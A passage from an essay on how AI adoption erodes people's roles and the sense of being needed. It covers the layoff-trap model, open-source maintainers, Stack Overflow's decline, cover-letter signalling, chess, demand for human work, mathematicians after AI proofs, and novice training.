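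The reply works while she is only lowering her fees. But when the alternative costs a few dollars a month, she would soon be paying people to come. Someone who visits for the payment doesn't need her in the sense she cares about. She can't buy that kind of need, so her offers then stop measuring what she is losing.

This argument risks counting against ordinary competition too. A baker who loses customers to a better baker also loses being needed, and nobody would restrict bakers for that reason. But those customers now need the second baker, so being needed has passed from one person to another, much like the $10 that passed from the doctor to her patient. When customers move to an AI system, perhaps a few people at the company that makes it are needed more, but no other person takes the baker's place.

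I think this is the clearest difference between the doctor's loss and an ordinary competitor's, though it doesn't start with AI.

The typist lost work to people who did their own typing, and no other typist gained it. She may then have become an office manager whom a whole department relied on. The loss lasts only if no such new roles appear or if they go to other people. Whether the people who stopped relying on her owe her anything is a separate moral question.

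### The AI layoff trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026) that automation can also cause an excess financial loss, because workers are customers too. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but the workers' lost spending hurts every firm that sells to them.

The model has N identical firms in one sector. Replacing a person with AI on one task saves a firm s = w − c, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the AI. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost income, from new jobs or from transfers, and workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore reduces demand in the sector by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate k.

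A firm bears only 1/N of the demand loss it causes, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would automate a share (s − ℓ)/k.

If the wage is 1, the AI's cost is 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, then s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35, and the best share for the firms together is 0.35. The table shows what they do instead. The money columns are in units of the wage, averaged over all tasks, and the profit column compares each outcome with no automation.

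| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Extra profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.012 | 0.53 |

With ten firms, automation wipes out most of the profit it could have brought, and workers also lose more. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the result a deadweight loss, meaning that it harms both firms and workers rather than transferring money from one to the other.

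Foreseeing this loss doesn't help firms avoid it, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Suppose all ten firms promise to stop automating at 0.35. A firm that breaks its promise and goes to 0.665 gains about 0.05 per task, while the other nine together lose about 0.10. If five of the ten kept an agreement among themselves, they would automate 0.525 and the others would stay at 0.665. Firms also can't easily check how much their rivals have automated, and much of the investment is hard to undo once a firm has cheated.

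Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost demand that falls on other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With ten firms, the tax is 0.315 and brings the automated share back to 0.35. A basic income does not change that share, because they model it as a fixed amount of extra spending, which raises a firm's profit by the same sum however much the firm automates. A tax on profits does not change it either, because the level of automation that maximises a firm's profit before the tax also maximises it after the tax.

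In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects that this result follows from the definition. He argues that a secure income would let people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which would raise η and shrink the trap. Falk and Tsoukalas do say they haven't judged every possible design. But whether basic income would raise η is an empirical question. Santens cites research that found Alaska's yearly dividend had no effect on overall employment and led to some increase in part-time work. That eases the worry that people would give up work, but it doesn't show that displaced workers recover more of their earnings.

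### How far the trap depends on its assumptions

The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best depends heavily on η, the share of lost income that workers recover. If η were 0.8 instead of 0.3, ten firms would automate 0.69 of their tasks, when the best level would be 0.60. At η = 1 the gap disappears, and above that firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1, because workers who lost their jobs in the past often suffered large and lasting cuts in pay.

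The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the gap narrows, but they argue that it is unlikely to close. With the numbers used here, if owners spent half their profits in the sector, ten firms would still automate about 0.64 of their tasks, and the best share would still be 0.35. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues more generally against stories of collapsing demand. The income that workers lose goes to somebody who spends or saves it, and savings fund investment. Albrecht wrote this in February 2026 about a different scenario, but it is a fair challenge to any single-sector model, where money spent elsewhere counts as lost.

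In Bayraktar's model of a whole economy, automation lowers consumption when ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers are highly exposed and existing equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when productivity grows more and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between these two outcomes.

Wages are also fixed in the basic model. If they fell from 1 to 0.6, the gap with ten firms would shrink from 0.315 to 0.189. This is because workers on lower pay have less spending to lose when a firm replaces them, so the smaller gap would do little to help the people earning 0.6.

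Falling prices are another reason to doubt that all of the loss is a net loss rather than a transfer. In the basic model, AI produces exactly as much per task as a person, so when spending falls, total output stays the same and the price drops. Buyers who still have money pay less for the goods, so they gain part of what the firms lose. Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and incomes in money, and they acknowledge in their discussion of more productive AI that this understates what consumers gain.

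*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) keeps the link between wages and demand but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its firms are local businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each can keep a full team of specialists or replace some of them with AI that it pays for by use. The full team earns a higher margin on every sale, but its salaries are a fixed cost. If keeping the full team adds 20 cents of margin per dollar of sales and $100,000 in salaries, it is more profitable only when sales exceed $500,000.

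Two outcomes can then be stable. If most firms keep their teams, local wages support enough sales to pay for them. If most automate, sales fall and no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone, even though every firm would earn more if they all rebuilt. Expectations matter here, unlike in the layoff trap, because a firm that expects its neighbours to rebuild has a reason to rebuild too. Banerjee and Wang therefore propose a temporary payment from automated firms to those that keep their teams. It could end once the teams were back, so a permanent tax would be unnecessary. Local ownership doesn't reliably help, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms.

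Neither paper tests its mechanism on data from real layoffs, so it is hard to know which kind of trap, if any, firms are in. Both are about demand and profits, and neither puts a value on having a role. If displaced workers got all their lost income back as a monthly transfer, the gap in the layoff trap would be zero, even if nobody relied on their work again. A tax that held automation to 35% of tasks could still leave the doctor with only paperwork.

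## Markets where buyers and users turn to AI

In the layoff trap, people lose out when firms stop paying them, whereas open-source maintainers can lose out even while more people use their work than ever.

### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change for free. Its maintainers fix bugs, answer users' questions and decide which changes to accept. Most don't charge for the code, but they benefit when people come to read the instructions or report a problem, because some of those visitors buy a paid extra, hire the maintainer as a consultant, or remember the maintainer when a job comes up.

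In "vibe coding", a person describes the program they want and an AI agent writes it, choosing which open-source packages to use. The person may never find out which ones it chose.

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model how this affects the supply of packages in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In their model, AI makes every package easier to use, which also makes new software cheaper to write because programmers build on existing packages. They call this the productivity channel. AI also keeps users away from the places where maintainers earn their return, which they call demand diversion.

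A developer in the model has to do the work of writing a package before learning how good it is, and then chooses whether to publish it or keep it private. Publishing takes further work on documentation and upkeep, so it is worthwhile only if the number of users times the reward per user is enough to justify that work. Let v be the share of use that goes through AI. If only direct users bring a reward, the average reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level, and the number of published packages eventually falls to the same fraction.

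The AI option multiplies the usefulness of each package by (1 − v)^(−1/θ), where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package themselves and using it through AI. When θ is high, people switch for even a slight advantage, so the benefit is small even if many people switch.

Koren and colleagues set θ at 3 or 4. With θ at 3, their other preferred values, and 70% of use going through AI, their formulas give these long-run changes:

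| | Change |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of each package | +49% |
| Packages that developers start writing | −74% |
| Packages published | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | −5% |
| Overall benefit to users | −36% |

Users lose overall because they have far fewer packages to choose from. In the model, this happens whenever people switch more readily between direct use and AI use than between packages. Koren and colleagues think this condition is plausible, but they had no direct estimate of how readily people switch packages, so they used one from a study of video games. They based θ on experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26 to 56%, and today's agents are far more capable. With 70% of use going through AI, users would break even if AI made each package about 2.2 times as useful, rather than the 1.5 times assumed in the table.

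So the prediction that users lose is fragile. The prediction about maintainers is more robust, because the number of published packages depends on the reward and not on how good the AI is. The reward per user could fall by at most 11% before fewer developers started packages than before. To stay within that limit, each person who used a package through AI would have to bring its maintainer at least 84% of what a direct user brings.

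The model doesn't show that the supply of open-source software has fallen. Koren and colleagues' most striking evidence concerns one product, Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reports that visits to the documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and that revenue fell by close to 80%. AI can also create unwanted work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, says that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which volunteers had to spend hours checking.

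Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more hopeful pattern in *From Conversation to Contribution*. They matched developers' saved conversations with AI assistants to the histories of more than 1,200 open-source projects. After developers on a project began using AI, the project tended to have more active contributors, and the work was less concentrated among a few people. Code quality did not broadly get worse. This fits the other half of Koren and colleagues' model, in which AI helps open source as long as only developers use it and everyone else still visits the projects. But Fang and colleagues did not measure whether those visits had stopped. Many of their projects were also young, and young projects often gain contributors anyway.

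When thousands of agents install a package, its maintainer is needed more than ever, in that thousands of programs would break without the package. But strangers no longer write to ask questions or say thank you. Some maintainers may not miss this, especially if a company pays them, but the role is less rewarding for those who worked partly for that response.

### Stack Overflow

Software packages at least keep their users. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and other programmers answer them for free, the people asking have nearly all gone. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these figures from the site's own database:

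| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. July 2026 had 1,442, which was slightly more than June.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain the fall of 39% between 2016 and 2022. Many newcomers found Stack Overflow unfriendly. In a sample of 968 posts by new users cited by PPC Land, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative scores. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from this older decline, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT. They estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT had cut activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*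 (2026) notes that the largest drops were in posts about the most widely used programming languages, where one would expect AI to help most.

Other communities held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, and its estimate rules out any fall in help-seeking larger than 3.4% around ChatGPT's launch. Perhaps people go to Reddit partly for the company of other people. But the main comparison covers only that period, when chatbots were much weaker, and the large changes in these communities came later.

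Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, asked which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow first. They used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics people had already discussed a lot, which gave AI models plenty to learn from.

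Han and colleagues base their conclusion that complex knowledge "persists" on shares of a shrinking total. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports 108,563 new questions in November 2022, and PPC Land counts 3,314 for December 2025. If the shares for Python held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 1,800. Someone who enjoys answering hard questions now finds far fewer of them, though there are also fewer easy ones to get through.

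People who still want a human answer may have to wait longer for it. On a sister site for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) treats AI as only a possible cause of the longer wait, because experienced members were already leaving before ChatGPT. Their share of the answers that askers accepted fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

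When someone asks an AI privately instead of posting a question, people who later search for the same problem lose a public answer that would have helped them. This loss is an externality, because the asker has no reason to count it. Later searchers may hardly notice it if they also ask an AI. The loss is clearer for people who answered questions because they liked being useful, but it is hard to say that the askers wronged them, since many askers had been ignored or scolded and now get an answer in seconds.

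### Cover letters

A cover letter can lose its value even though the employer still opens it, because it works partly by taking effort to write. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a demanding act, such as earning a degree, can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. By the same logic, an employer can learn something from a letter that addresses the details of a job if strong applicants are more willing to take the trouble to write one. The employer no longer learns much once anyone can produce such a letter with one click.

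Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely each letter engaged with the job, and click records to estimate how long each applicant spent on the letter.

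Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped an applicant about as much as asking $26 less for the job. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, so this was a large advantage for an average of a minute and a half of work. By mid-2024, the same improvement was worth about $15.

The old letters were informative because applicants who spent longer on them wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When freelancers used the website's own AI writing tool, the letters that took less time scored higher, and better letters no longer predicted better work.

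To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Strong applicants also tended to need higher pay, which hurt them when employers had to choose mostly on price. The total gain from trade fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time on letters, so most of what the strong applicants lost went to somebody else, as in ordinary competition. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and real letters hadn't lost all their value.

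*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) shows more clearly the effect on people who write their own letters. It covers the same website in 2023, when the site gave the AI writing tool to freelancers on some paid plans. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Afterwards, the link between how well a letter was tailored and whether it won a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% even for letters written without it.

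An applicant who refused to use AI and put in as much effort as before therefore seems to have got less in return. The 36% figure may overstate the harm to such people, though, because some freelancers who didn't use the website's tool were probably using ChatGPT instead.

Employers looked elsewhere for information. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's record of past work on the site grew 22% stronger, which helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or in what they paid. So an applicant who wants to keep writing letters without AI can still find work if she has some other way to show what she can do, since even a well-written letter no longer shows it.

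### When other people's AI helps

In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played in groups of three, and unassisted players did slightly better than those who delegated. Each player held coloured chips whose value differed from player to player, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately decided whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade.

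Every group played three games. In one, players could ask an AI to recommend a move; in another, they could ask it to criticise a move they had drafted; and in the third, they could let it act for them. Scores are fractions of the best total the group could have achieved. In the games with delegation, players who made all their own proposals averaged 0.218, compared with 0.179 in an earlier study where nobody had AI.

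People often proposed cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but miss possible gains. The AI proposed larger trades. Because a trade needs someone to accept it, the AI had to offer something the other side would want, and players without AI could accept those offers too. Each trade also changed what players held, which affected the trades they could make later.

It isn't certain that this is why the unassisted players did well. Their advantage over players in the earlier study could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players also chose whether to delegate, so the better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. This is more likely given that players who didn't use AI gained nothing in the games where AI only recommended moves, even though those games had about as many good AI-assisted trades. The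 researchers also hid who was using AI, and players might have been more suspicious of the same offers if they had known.

Even so, delegation could help bystanders in this game because a player who delegates still needs another person to trade with. By contrast, a patient who takes a rash to an AI service no longer needs the doctor. Delegation is more likely to help people who abstain when it changes how others deal with them than when it lets others do without them.

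### Wanting the result or wanting the person

Some buyers will still want a person to do the work. One way to identify them is to imagine how they would react if they learned that a machine had secretly done it just as well. A patient whose cream cleared up a rash would probably not mind, because he relied on the doctor for the result. But someone who had spent a year confiding in a therapist would feel cheated, because she had relied on the therapist as a person.

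Many roles provide both a service and a personal relationship. A family doctor writes prescriptions and also knows that a patient's mother died in the spring. As AI gets better and cheaper, patients who mainly want the prescription have more reason to leave, and the doctor has to earn her living from those who also value their relationship with her.

Chess is the usual example of a human activity that survived machines becoming better at it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any human. But chess is more popular than ever. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Very few people watch tournaments between programs, although the standard of play is much higher.

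Chess spectators want to watch a person try to win under pressure, and a machine's better moves don't give them that. This also makes chess a limited guide to other work. Hardly anyone paid a grandmaster for a good move because they needed it for something else. So when machines began to find better moves, chess players had few customers of that kind to lose, while doctors have a great many.

Competitive chess players also may not consult a program during a game, and organisers scan them for hidden devices. In correspondence chess, where players have days to send each move, the main international federation allows programs, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw. People still play it, but a player's own skill rarely decides a game. Popular demand for human chess depends on the ban on programs as well as on what spectators like.

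Cinemas used to hire musicians to accompany silent films, and thousands lost their jobs when films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s. Audiences had come for the film and were content with recorded music, while people who went to hear a particular band kept buying tickets.

### What people say and what they pay

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 US adults about AI in 940 occupations. Given what AI could do at the time, the respondents supported automating about 30% of the occupations. That rose to 58% when the researchers described an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Much of the resistance was therefore about quality, and we should expect it to weaken as AI improves. But people found it morally repugnant to automate about 12% of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, however good the AI was.

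This is some of the best evidence that people can still want human workers after machines become better at the job, but it doesn't measure demand. A person can think that a machine should never be a priest and still not go to church. People who want a role to stay human may also expect somebody else to keep it in business, like the residents of Ithaca who were glad to have a train they rarely took.

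Experiments with art come closer to measuring demand. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made, even when people couldn't tell them from human ones. Human work also seemed more creative when people saw it beside AI work. This suggests that cheap AI pictures could raise the value of some human ones, if buyers believe the labels.

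But people don't always act on this preference. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025), the economist Martin Abel describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. The researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that Brown had. Readers who thought AI had written it judged it more harshly, for example as less authentic. The story then broke off, and readers could give up part of their payment for taking part to read the ending. Both groups gave up about the same amount, yet almost 40% of the readers said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI.

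A reader in the middle of a story wants the story itself because they want to know what happens. In other purchases, who made the work may matter more. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were keener to buy handmade goods as presents for someone they loved than for someone they knew less well. The buyers seemed to feel that the maker had put love into the object.

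Sales in a real market are more discouraging for human sellers. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large online marketplace for stock images, which companies use in websites and brochures. After the marketplace began accepting AI-made images, buyers bought more images overall, and the number of sellers who didn't use AI fell. A company that needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure rarely cares who made it. Human artists might do better selling paintings for people's homes, but much of the work that illustrators live on is more like the brochure picture.

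### How many people this demand can support

If 50,000 people want to spend an hour a week watching humans play chess, two players can satisfy all of them at once. But a therapist has to see each client separately, so if 50,000 people each want an hour a week alone with a human therapist, and a therapist can see 25 clients a week, they need 2,000 therapists.

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few stars earn so much in markets where one performance can reach everyone. Most people choose the best performer, so someone slightly less good earns far less. There are around 2,000 chess grandmasters, and many make their living mainly by teaching. A private lesson, like therapy, takes as much of the teacher's time as the pupil's, so one teacher can't serve everyone.

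A lasting preference for human workers could support many jobs if it is strongest in work such as caregiving, as Friis and Riley's survey suggests. The United States has about four million home health and personal care aides. But the person who wants a human carer often isn't the one who pays. Public programmes cover much of this care, the aides earn little, and a government under pressure to save money may decide that a machine is good enough.

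Demand for human work also has to be concentrated enough to sustain it. Imagine a town with 6,000 patients and ten medical practices, each of which needs 600 patients to stay open. Suppose AI can do everything the doctors do, and one patient in ten still insists on a human. Those 600 patients can keep one practice open if they all go to it. If they stay with their own doctors instead, each practice has about 60 patients and all ten close, leaving the town with no human doctor.

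A practice could also try to survive on 60 patients by charging each of them ten times as much. Some people would pay that, as some already pay for private doctors with very short patient lists. The role would still exist, and the doctor might enjoy having more time for each patient. But if she had wanted to look after everyone in the neighbourhood, including those who could barely afford her before, she could no longer do that.

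## Professions that need learners, colleagues and unsolved problems

The family doctor can keep her practice open as long as 600 patients stay with her. Research mathematicians depend instead on a supply of unsolved problems. In 2026 a few organisations used AI to solve so many of these problems that the job changed for the whole profession.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, lists the results that followed. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which most people in the field had believed. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. On 6 October it released full or partial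 solutions to 372 more open problems. On 20 November Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, would call this a "checklist" measure, because it counts answers to already listed questions and leaves out new questions and ideas. But it is the right measure for someone whose job was to work on the listed problems.

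The Ithaca railway closed because many travellers made small choices, but a single laboratory can use up unsolved problems in mathematics. Even if every university mathematician had refused to use AI, OpenAI could still have solved the 372 problems, and nobody else could then have been the first to solve them. djbinder points out that a theorem stays proved, whereas Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines get.

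Mathematicians have always taken open problems away from each other by solving them. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, everyone else who had hoped to prove it first lost the chance. But they could move to another hard problem and expect it to stay open for years.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* by imagining G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked for all those bizarre identities. The reply seems right on that point, since nobody has ever needed permission to prove a theorem. A better complaint would be about what the release used up.

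### What mathematicians lost

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He might still prove theorems for enjoyment or edification, but he would no longer have the role of someone whose proofs were needed. He also no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

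Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, gave a talk at Berkeley. He told an audience of about 150 students and researchers that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the audience was angry, and he couldn't get through a slide without more questions.

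Some people lost the problem they had been working on. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Her husband, Aaronson, quoted her first reactions on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but she could also imagine a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. She still thought there might be a more natural proof, so she has work left to do on the problem, though fewer people are waiting for a second proof than were waiting for the first.

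Mathematicians also lost some of their priority, the credit for being first, which had rewarded a lot of tedious work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes adding a new theorem to the last slide of a conference talk. He was leaving research and never wrote out the proof, but hoped a young mathematician would. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. A company that releases hundreds of nearly unreadable proofs may create the same problem, because someone still has to make sense of them after the credit for being first has gone.

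Doctoral students may be worst affected. A student needs a problem that a beginner can solve in about four years and that nobody else will solve sooner. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which is less than many students are paid in a month. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and more than 90% of them remained unsolved. But a supervisor can't easily tell which will stay unsolved for four years, especially while the models are improving.

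### What remains

Mathematicians can still prove theorems for pleasure and try to understand them. Bessis argued in April, before these results, that understanding had always been the point. He took his motto from the mathematician William Thurston, who thought mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves.

One of Bessis's favourite results was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted those definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book. But Bessis made his name with a different paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He says mathematicians get no credit for definitions, lose standing for explaining things, and win the best jobs by proving the hardest theorems.

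AI could therefore ruin the system that paid people to pursue understanding, even if it left understanding itself untouched. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) use the mathematician Terence Tao's term "proof scarcity" for the conditions under which journals, careers and doctoral programmes developed, when correct proofs of hard results were rare. Hampshire (2026), a doctoral student, writes in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* about what happens when proofs are plentiful. People could still learn mathematics, teach it and write proofs for fun, but Hampshire expected to be doing it in the evenings, because universities pay mathematicians to prove theorems and nobody would pay for the rest.

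Universities could change what they pay academics to do. In October, 32 mathematicians meeting at Harvard recommended that departments change what they reward and put students and early-career researchers first, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and mentoring, and less by papers alone.

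A week after the Harvard summit, the Royal Society held a larger meeting in London, which more than 750 people watched online. Ben Green of Oxford opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat", Plus Maths reported in *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. The meeting covered publishing, professional recognition and human understanding, according to *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10.

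The profession had already drawn up some norms in June. The London Mathematical Society's summary of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) says that researchers should disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for their results and cite earlier work properly. These rules help people get fair credit, but they don't prevent someone else from using AI to solve the problem a student is working on.

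The larger disagreement is about whether anyone will need human understanding. For now, people still seem to have plenty to do. Pagel reports that nobody has read the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A version for human readers would run to more than 250,000 pages. Leech and colleagues noted in October that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

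In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that reading a theorem, criticising it and using it elsewhere is essential work, because this is how mathematicians come to believe it. They think there isn't enough human attention to do this for hundreds of machine-made papers at once. The proof checker Lean weakens part of their argument, since a computer can now check a proof that nobody has read, but the check doesn't show what the proof is good for.

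Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, predicts that people won't need to understand mathematics. AI systems would do it, other AI systems would use it in science and engineering, and firms that waited for humans to understand the results would lose to firms that didn't. Borretti also expects AI to become better than people at teaching and at choosing problems. This is conjecture, but it extends the worry about delegation to people who become mathematicians partly so that others can rely on their understanding, since they could lose that role as well.

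One reply is that choosing what to study depends on what people want as well as on skill. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Even if an AI could predict very accurately which questions will prove fruitful, people might still prefer to spend their lives on others. That choice supports a profession only if students, colleagues or funders also care about those questions.

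### How experts train their successors

Anyone who explains or judges the new mathematics will need years of training. Many mathematicians trained by proving minor results under someone more experienced. Lawyers, doctors and programmers also learned much of their work by doing routine tasks for a senior colleague and watching how that colleague handled the hard ones.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this exchange with people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody can write it down completely, so a novice has to learn it by working beside the expert. In the model, the novice ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. To produce anything, an expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't do.

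A simplified example shows why automation can help at first and do harm later. Suppose one expert in eight is at least twice as skilled as the weakest expert, and one in 64 is at least four times as skilled. If each working expert needs eight novices, the best eighth of experts employ all the novices. The weakest member of the next generation is then twice as skilled as the weakest of this one, and skill doubles every generation.

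Suppose machines take over half of the novices' tasks, so that each expert needs only four novices. The best quarter of the experts can then work, and every novice still has a job. But half of the novices who would have learned from the top eighth now learn from someone less skilled, so skill grows by only 59% per generation.

The following compares total output with that of an economy that never automated, assuming that each working expert's output is proportional to skill and the machines are free.

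| | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| When the machines arrive | +59% |
| One generation later | +26% |
| Two generations later | 0% |
| Three generations later | −21% |

The first two generations gain because more experts are working. The losses fall on people who weren't alive when the firms made their decisions. Ide finds that these losses can outweigh the gains even when future income counts for less than present income.

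Novices earn more later if they train under a better mentor, so many would pay for a place with a top expert if they could. But they start with no money, and banks won't lend them any because they can't repossess what a novice learns. The most novices can offer is to work for nothing, and automation makes that work less valuable. An expert who replaces four of them with a machine doesn't bear the loss in their future earnings. That loss happens because novices can't borrow, so it is more than an effect of ordinary competition, even though it arises through hiring and wages.

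Automation can also speed up learning. If the same software saved the expert enough time to run two cases at once, with four novices on each, the expert would again employ eight novices and skill would go back to doubling. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI suggests displacement more than this kind of expansion, but calls it preliminary.

The model also assumes that novices can learn tacit skills only from people. If juniors now learn faster with AI, as the senior engineer at Anthropic thought, mentors matter less to productivity than Ide assumes, but the engineer would still have fewer people to teach.

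### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published some of the best-known evidence about junior jobs in August 2025, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had stayed steady or grown.

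Ide cites five studies, the latest from 2026, in which junior workers did relatively worse in occupations more exposed to AI. In one of them, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared American firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell in the adopting firms relative to the others. This was mainly because the adopting firms hired fewer people, rather than dismissing more, so the decline would be easy to miss in a count of layoffs.

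Critics have suggested other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to account for these by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm wouldn't count as an effect of AI. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring juniors first, whether or not it uses AI.

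Research from Denmark found much less change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours, and in 2025 they reported almost no effect on either. Their data come from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less of a junior employee's job than it can now, so they are weaker evidence about 2026.

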